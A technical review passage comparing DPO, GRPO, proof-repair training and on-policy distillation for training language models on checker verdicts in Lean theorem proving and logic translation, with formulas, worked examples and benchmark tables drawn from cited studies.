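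The closest results with preference pairs come from arithmetic. PORT trained Falcon2 on GSM8K with random digits, which raised its score on joining the last letters of words from 16.7% to 18.7% but did not improve its score on science questions. *Reflect Rewrite Repeat* combines SFT and DPO on simple arithmetic, with exact feedback, and reports competitive results on harder reasoning tests.

Gains on informal mathematics benchmarks don't by themselves demonstrate formal proving ability, as Jiang and colleagues warn in their survey. *LEAP* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve Olympiad problems in ordinary language but proved only 3.3% of the advanced set in Lean, with 128 attempts at each problem. Giving it a correct informal proof did not increase the number it solved. Systems built around Lean did far better the same year, so the obstacle was writing valid Lean rather than finding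 the mathematical idea.

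## When is reinforcement learning on the checker's verdict the better choice?

Preference training usually uses a fixed set of answer pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and the checker scores them, so the data reflect the model as it changes. Reinforcement learning is therefore the better choice when answers are easy to sample and check. Fixed pairs make more sense when each label is expensive or several models will share the data. The choice of loss seems to matter less than whether the data are refreshed, because DPO with regularly refreshed pairs is close to GRPO, the usual form of reinforcement learning for tasks with a checker.

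### How GRPO uses a group of verdicts

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G answers, and the checker gives each one a reward r, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The advantage of answer i compares its reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ) · Aᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

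Here nᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the clipped term stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token in an answer with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by 20%. The last term penalises moving away from the reference model.

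Suppose a model translates a story into logic four times, and only one translation gives the right verdict. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

| Translation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The one that passes | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73 |
| Each of the three that fail | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58 |

If all four answers fail or all four pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of a pass/fail update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(k(G − k)) / G when k of the G answers pass. The update is therefore largest when the answers are evenly split between passes and failures.

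Groups with identical verdicts are common. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all the verdicts will match in 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of sixteen. Bay and Yearick made the same calculation for about 216,000 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64.

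A variant called DAPO discards these groups and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation it learned fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. (The simulation gave each problem a single adjustable success rate and did not use a language model.)

DPO can't form a pair from such a group either. But if every sampled answer fails, a dataset builder can take the chosen answer from a human or a stronger model, which ordinary GRPO doesn't allow because it trains only on answers the model wrote itself.

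### GRPO with two samples

GRPO with a group of two answers is very similar to DPO. If one answer passes and the other fails, their advantages are +1 and −1. If both get the same verdict, the group has no effect. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) describes two-answer GRPO as an online version of DPO. Both methods make the passing answer more probable and the failing one less probable, but DPO's push weakens as the gap between their probabilities grows, while GRPO's stays the same until clipping stops it. GRPO also averages over each answer's tokens and draws its pairs from the current model.

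The similarity extends to larger groups. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with pass/fail rewards and no clipping, GRPO's update is a positively weighted sum of the comparisons that DPO makes.

The weights can differ a great deal when rewards have more than two levels. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives the example of two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. In a group of their own, they get advantages of +1 and −1. Adding answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 puts the second answer above average and raises its advantage to about +0.4. GRPO makes the same answer less probable in the first group and more probable in the second. This can't happen with pass/fail verdicts, because a pass is never below average.

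Wu and colleagues compared training with groups of two and sixteen samples on mathematics problems in ordinary language. On average, models trained with groups of two reached 98.1% of the accuracy of those trained with groups of sixteen, using an eighth of the samples and about a fifth of the time. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.2% to 75.2% on MATH-500 with groups of two and to 75.9% with groups of sixteen.

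The 98.1% figure overstates how much of the training gain the smaller groups achieve, because it includes accuracy the models had before training. Another model, DS-1.5B, started at 65.1% on the same test and reached 74.4% with groups of two samples and 76.0% with groups of sixteen, so the smaller groups achieved about 85% of the larger groups' gain.

Small groups are not necessarily worse on hard problems if the total number of samples is the same. For a problem with a 5% success rate, a group of two samples has a 9.5% chance of containing both a pass and a failure. The chance that at least one of eight such groups contains both is 55%, compared with 56% for one group of sixteen.

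### What fixed pairs save and what they lose

Vishwanadha and colleagues labelled their FOLIO translations once and reused the labels for four models and two preference losses. Wu and colleagues sampled 1.2 million answers for GRPO with groups of sixteen, and would have had to sample new ones to train another model. Sampling is usually the slowest part of this kind of training, and Jiao and colleagues found that GRPO took more than twice as long as DPO.

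Some labels also take too much computation to replace often. Lean can run a single tactic quickly, but scoring tactics as Shi and colleagues do could take hundreds of thousands of proof searches per round. Repeating that every few dozen training steps would be impractical.

Fixed pairs only cover mistakes made by an earlier model or a different one. Suppose DPO teaches a model not to use ∧ when translating "Strikers are soccer players", but some of the lost probability goes to a formula with a missing bracket. No pair contains that formula, so the loss doesn't suppress it. GRPO would soon sample the broken formula, the solver would reject it, and training would make it less probable.

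Refreshing the pairs has much the same effect, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that a GRPO loss added little to DPO on fresh solutions. GRPO also doesn't require perfectly fresh answers. For training on older samples, Yao et al., in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, recommend limiting how far each update moves the model and choosing or weighting the data deliberately.

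### Fixed pairs, fresh pairs and GRPO in Lean

*Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches on the same prover. The researchers started with ReProver, a step-by-step prover that looks up relevant theorems before it proposes a tactic. At each state of a human-written proof, the model proposed eight tactics, and the researchers added the human's tactic if it was missing. Lean then ran every tactic once. Labelling the tactics took little computation because it didn't require finishing a proof.

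For GRPO, an invalid tactic earned 0 and a valid one earned

2 · log(1 + e^((goals before − goals after) / 2)).

This gives the following rewards:

| Result of the tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lean returns an error | 0 |
| One goal becomes two | 0.95 |
| The number of goals stays the same | 1.39 |
| One goal is solved | 1.95 |

The reward measures progress only roughly. In the theorem about adding three numbers in reverse order, a rewrite that advances the proof earns 1.39, the same as one that restores the original goal. A proof by induction normally begins by splitting one goal into two, so its first step earns less than a tactic that makes no progress.

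Each DPO pair had a valid chosen tactic and an invalid rejected one. One version of DPO used about 251,000 fixed pairs that ReProver had produced before training. The other, like GRPO, updated the tactic-proposing model every 50 steps. In the table's DPO rows, the chosen tactic was the valid one to which the model gave the lowest probability. The last column gives the percentage of test theorems proved in one search.

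| Training | Valid tactics among the top 8 (%) | States with no valid tactic (%) | Average tactic length (tokens) | Theorems proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReProver) | 40.8 | 12.7 | 22 | 52.8 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 35.7 | 29.8 | 116 | 31.3 |
| DPO, refreshed pairs | 44.8 | 11.9 | 27 | 50.9 |
| GRPO | 51.0 | 7.4 | 20 | 53.2 |

Refreshing the pairs had by far the largest effect. Rajaee and colleagues also tried two other ways of pairing tactics, and in all three cases refreshing the pairs raised the share of theorems proved by 14 to 20 percentage points compared with keeping them fixed.

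They suspect that the pairs contained a misleading link between a tactic's length and its validity, which pushed the model towards long tactics. Likelihood displacement could also explain the result, because DPO on bare SQL queries also made the output longer and more often broken. The long tactics never appear as rejected examples when the pairs are fixed, but they do within 50 steps when the pairs are refreshed.

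GRPO's gain of about 2.4 points over refreshed DPO is harder to interpret. GRPO's reward counted goals, while the DPO pairs recorded only whether a tactic was valid. The researchers don't report testing DPO with pairs built from goal counts, or GRPO with a reward for validity alone, so the gain could come from the loss, the reward or both.

GRPO increased the share of theorems proved by less than half a percentage point over the untrained prover. Its clearer benefit was speed, since the trained prover needed up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems. DPO with refreshed pairs produced more valid tactics than ReProver but proved fewer theorems, so validity alone is a poor training target.

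### How the leading provers learn from Lean

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, released in 2024, was an early prover trained with GRPO. It wrote a whole proof at once, and Lean checked the result. If Lean found an error, the search could keep the part before the error and continue from there. Several leading open provers of 2025 also used reinforcement learning with Lean's verdict as the reward, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 (Li, Tian and Wang, *Compile to Compress*, 2026).

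Reinforcement learning on the checker's verdict suits provers that write whole proofs, because every attempt gets its own verdict and the model can sample many attempts at once. Step-by-step provers have more often relied on expert iteration. Xin and colleagues added DPO on Lean's errors to the first BFS-Prover, but *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* describes no preference stage for BFS-Prover-V2. V2's training gives tactics on a finished proof a reward of 1 and all others 0, and SFT uses only the rewarded tactics.

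What happens after each round of search also changed. In the first version, a round that found few new proofs led to DPO. In the second, a round that finds a modest number of proofs leads to more SFT of the current model. If a round finds very many proofs, or progress stalls, the researchers train a new model from the base model. If progress has stalled, they first have the best prover re-solve all the old problems, which often gives shorter proofs. They also remove tactics that the model finds either very obvious or very surprising, because the surprising ones are often needlessly complicated.

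The table shows MiniF2F results for provers from this period:

| Prover | Training on Lean's results | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover, 7B | SFT, then DPO on errors | 73.0 |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7B | SFT | 82.4 |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | SFT | 86.1 |
| Kimina-Prover, 72B | Reinforcement learning | 87.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | Reinforcement learning | 88.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 92.2 |

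The search budgets and training data differ, so the table doesn't show how the training methods rank. For example, BFS-Prover-V2 had about 3 million practice problems, more than three times as many as the first version. But the rise from 73.0% to 82.4% at the same model size shows that a step-by-step prover can improve greatly without preference pairs.

The best results now come from larger systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites late-September leaderboard data in which Humanfia, NEAR AI and Forall have joined Aleph Prover in reporting a full score on PutnamBench. Leaderboards give little information about how such systems were trained, so these scores don't show which method is best.

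Some systems still use preference pairs in more specialised roles. OptProver uses them to improve tactic choice after expert iteration, and Mathesis uses them to translate problems into Lean statements. Li, Tian and Wang use them to train a model that selects which failed proof to work on next.

### Learning to repair a failed proof

Training on a preference pair is meant to make a failed proof less probable. Repair training instead puts the failed proof in the prompt with the compiler's message and trains the model to write a corrected version, without directly lowering the failed proof's probability. For the addition theorem, the prompt could contain the faulty line `rw [Nat.add_comm b c]`, the current goal and Lean's message that the goal does not contain `b + c`. The target would be a proof with that line replaced by `rw [Nat.add_comm a b]`.

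In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,125 such examples from 39,492 correct proofs. They replaced a theorem or tactic with a similar one, or had a language model rewrite one or more lines, and kept the versions that Lean rejected. After SFT on these examples, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model repaired 27.4% of the test proofs in one attempt, up from 1.1%. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 repaired 26.8% without this training.

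Most of the test errors were artificial, however, and the improvement was uneven. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel prover rose from 12.7% to 36.8% on swapped theorems but fell from 20.0% to 18.5% on single lines written by a language model. Those lines are probably closer to the mistakes a prover actually makes. LogicLLaMA also gained more from training on real mistakes.

Li and colleagues trained a prover to repair its own failed proofs. They sampled several proofs of each problem from the prover, paired a failed one with a correct one, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write an analysis leading from the first to the second. After SFT on these repairs, the prover used expert iteration to repair its latest failed attempts and learn from the successful repairs.

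At test time, the prover can start again or repair any earlier attempt. A second model, the value model, learns from preference pairs which option is most promising. In one kind of pair, a later attempt in a successful chain of repairs ranks above an earlier one. In the other, a fresh start ranks above an attempt that never led to a proof.

The table gives the number of PutnamBench problems solved, out of 660, with 256 attempts at each:

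| Training | Kimina-Prover 8B | Goedel-Prover-V2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 41 |
| SFT on correct proofs only | 16 | 44 |
| Repair training, random choice of what to try next | 21 | 104 |
| Repair training, choice guided by the value model | 25 | 110 |

The models in the second row are a useful control because they trained on nearly twice as many examples, all correct proofs. More SFT therefore doesn't explain the gains from repair training. But only the repair models received Lean's messages during the test, so part of the gain may come from that feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2 already had a self-correction mode, which solved 86 problems with a budget of 184.

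The preference-trained value model helped one prover solve four more problems and the other six more, far fewer than Goedel gained from repair training. Neither repair study compares its method with DPO or GRPO on the same failed proofs.

### A teacher's probabilities instead of a verdict

On-policy distillation is an alternative for translation into logic. A small student model writes a translation, and a larger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's text. If c is extra information that only the teacher receives, the loss is

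(1/n) Σᵢ KL(teacher(· | c, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)).

The student gets feedback on each token instead of one verdict on the whole translation, so it can learn from a prompt where all its attempts would fail and GRPO would learn nothing. But the method needs a teacher that is better at the task.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, tested two kinds of extra information. One was the reference formulas for the story. The other was a short instruction that applied to every story, such as to use one fixed predicate name per concept or to write every general rule with an explicit ∀. The student was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher had 4 billion. The table estimates how often the student would get the right verdict from the theorem prover Vampire in four attempts out of four:

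| Training | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 28.9 | 42.5 |
| Distillation on the teacher's translations | 28.0 | 40.8 | 73.2 |
| On-policy, no extra information | 33.2 | 53.2 | 82.5 |
| On-policy, teacher has the reference formulas | 42.0 | 58.2 | 89.1 |
| On-policy, teacher has the best instruction | 46.2 | 70.3 | 83.6 |

On-policy data helped on all three datasets, as the second and third rows show. The last row is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of five instructions for each dataset. The instruction about predicate names was the best for ProverQA but lowered the PrOntoQA score by 15.9 points.

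Yu and colleagues say the instructions work because they target the student's formatting mistakes, but that may not be the reason. On ProverQA, inconsistent names affected only 2.8% of the untrained student's translations and became slightly more common after training with the instruction about names. Most of the improvement came with fewer unreadable formulas, missing quantifiers and mistranslated cases of exclusive "or".

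Reference formulas had a clearer disadvantage on new data. When the student trained on ProofWriter with a teacher that had them, it scored about 19% on ProverQA, below its 22.5% before training. With the instruction about names, it scored 37.3%. Yu and colleagues did not compare distillation with DPO or GRPO, so we don't know whether it works better than training on solver verdicts.
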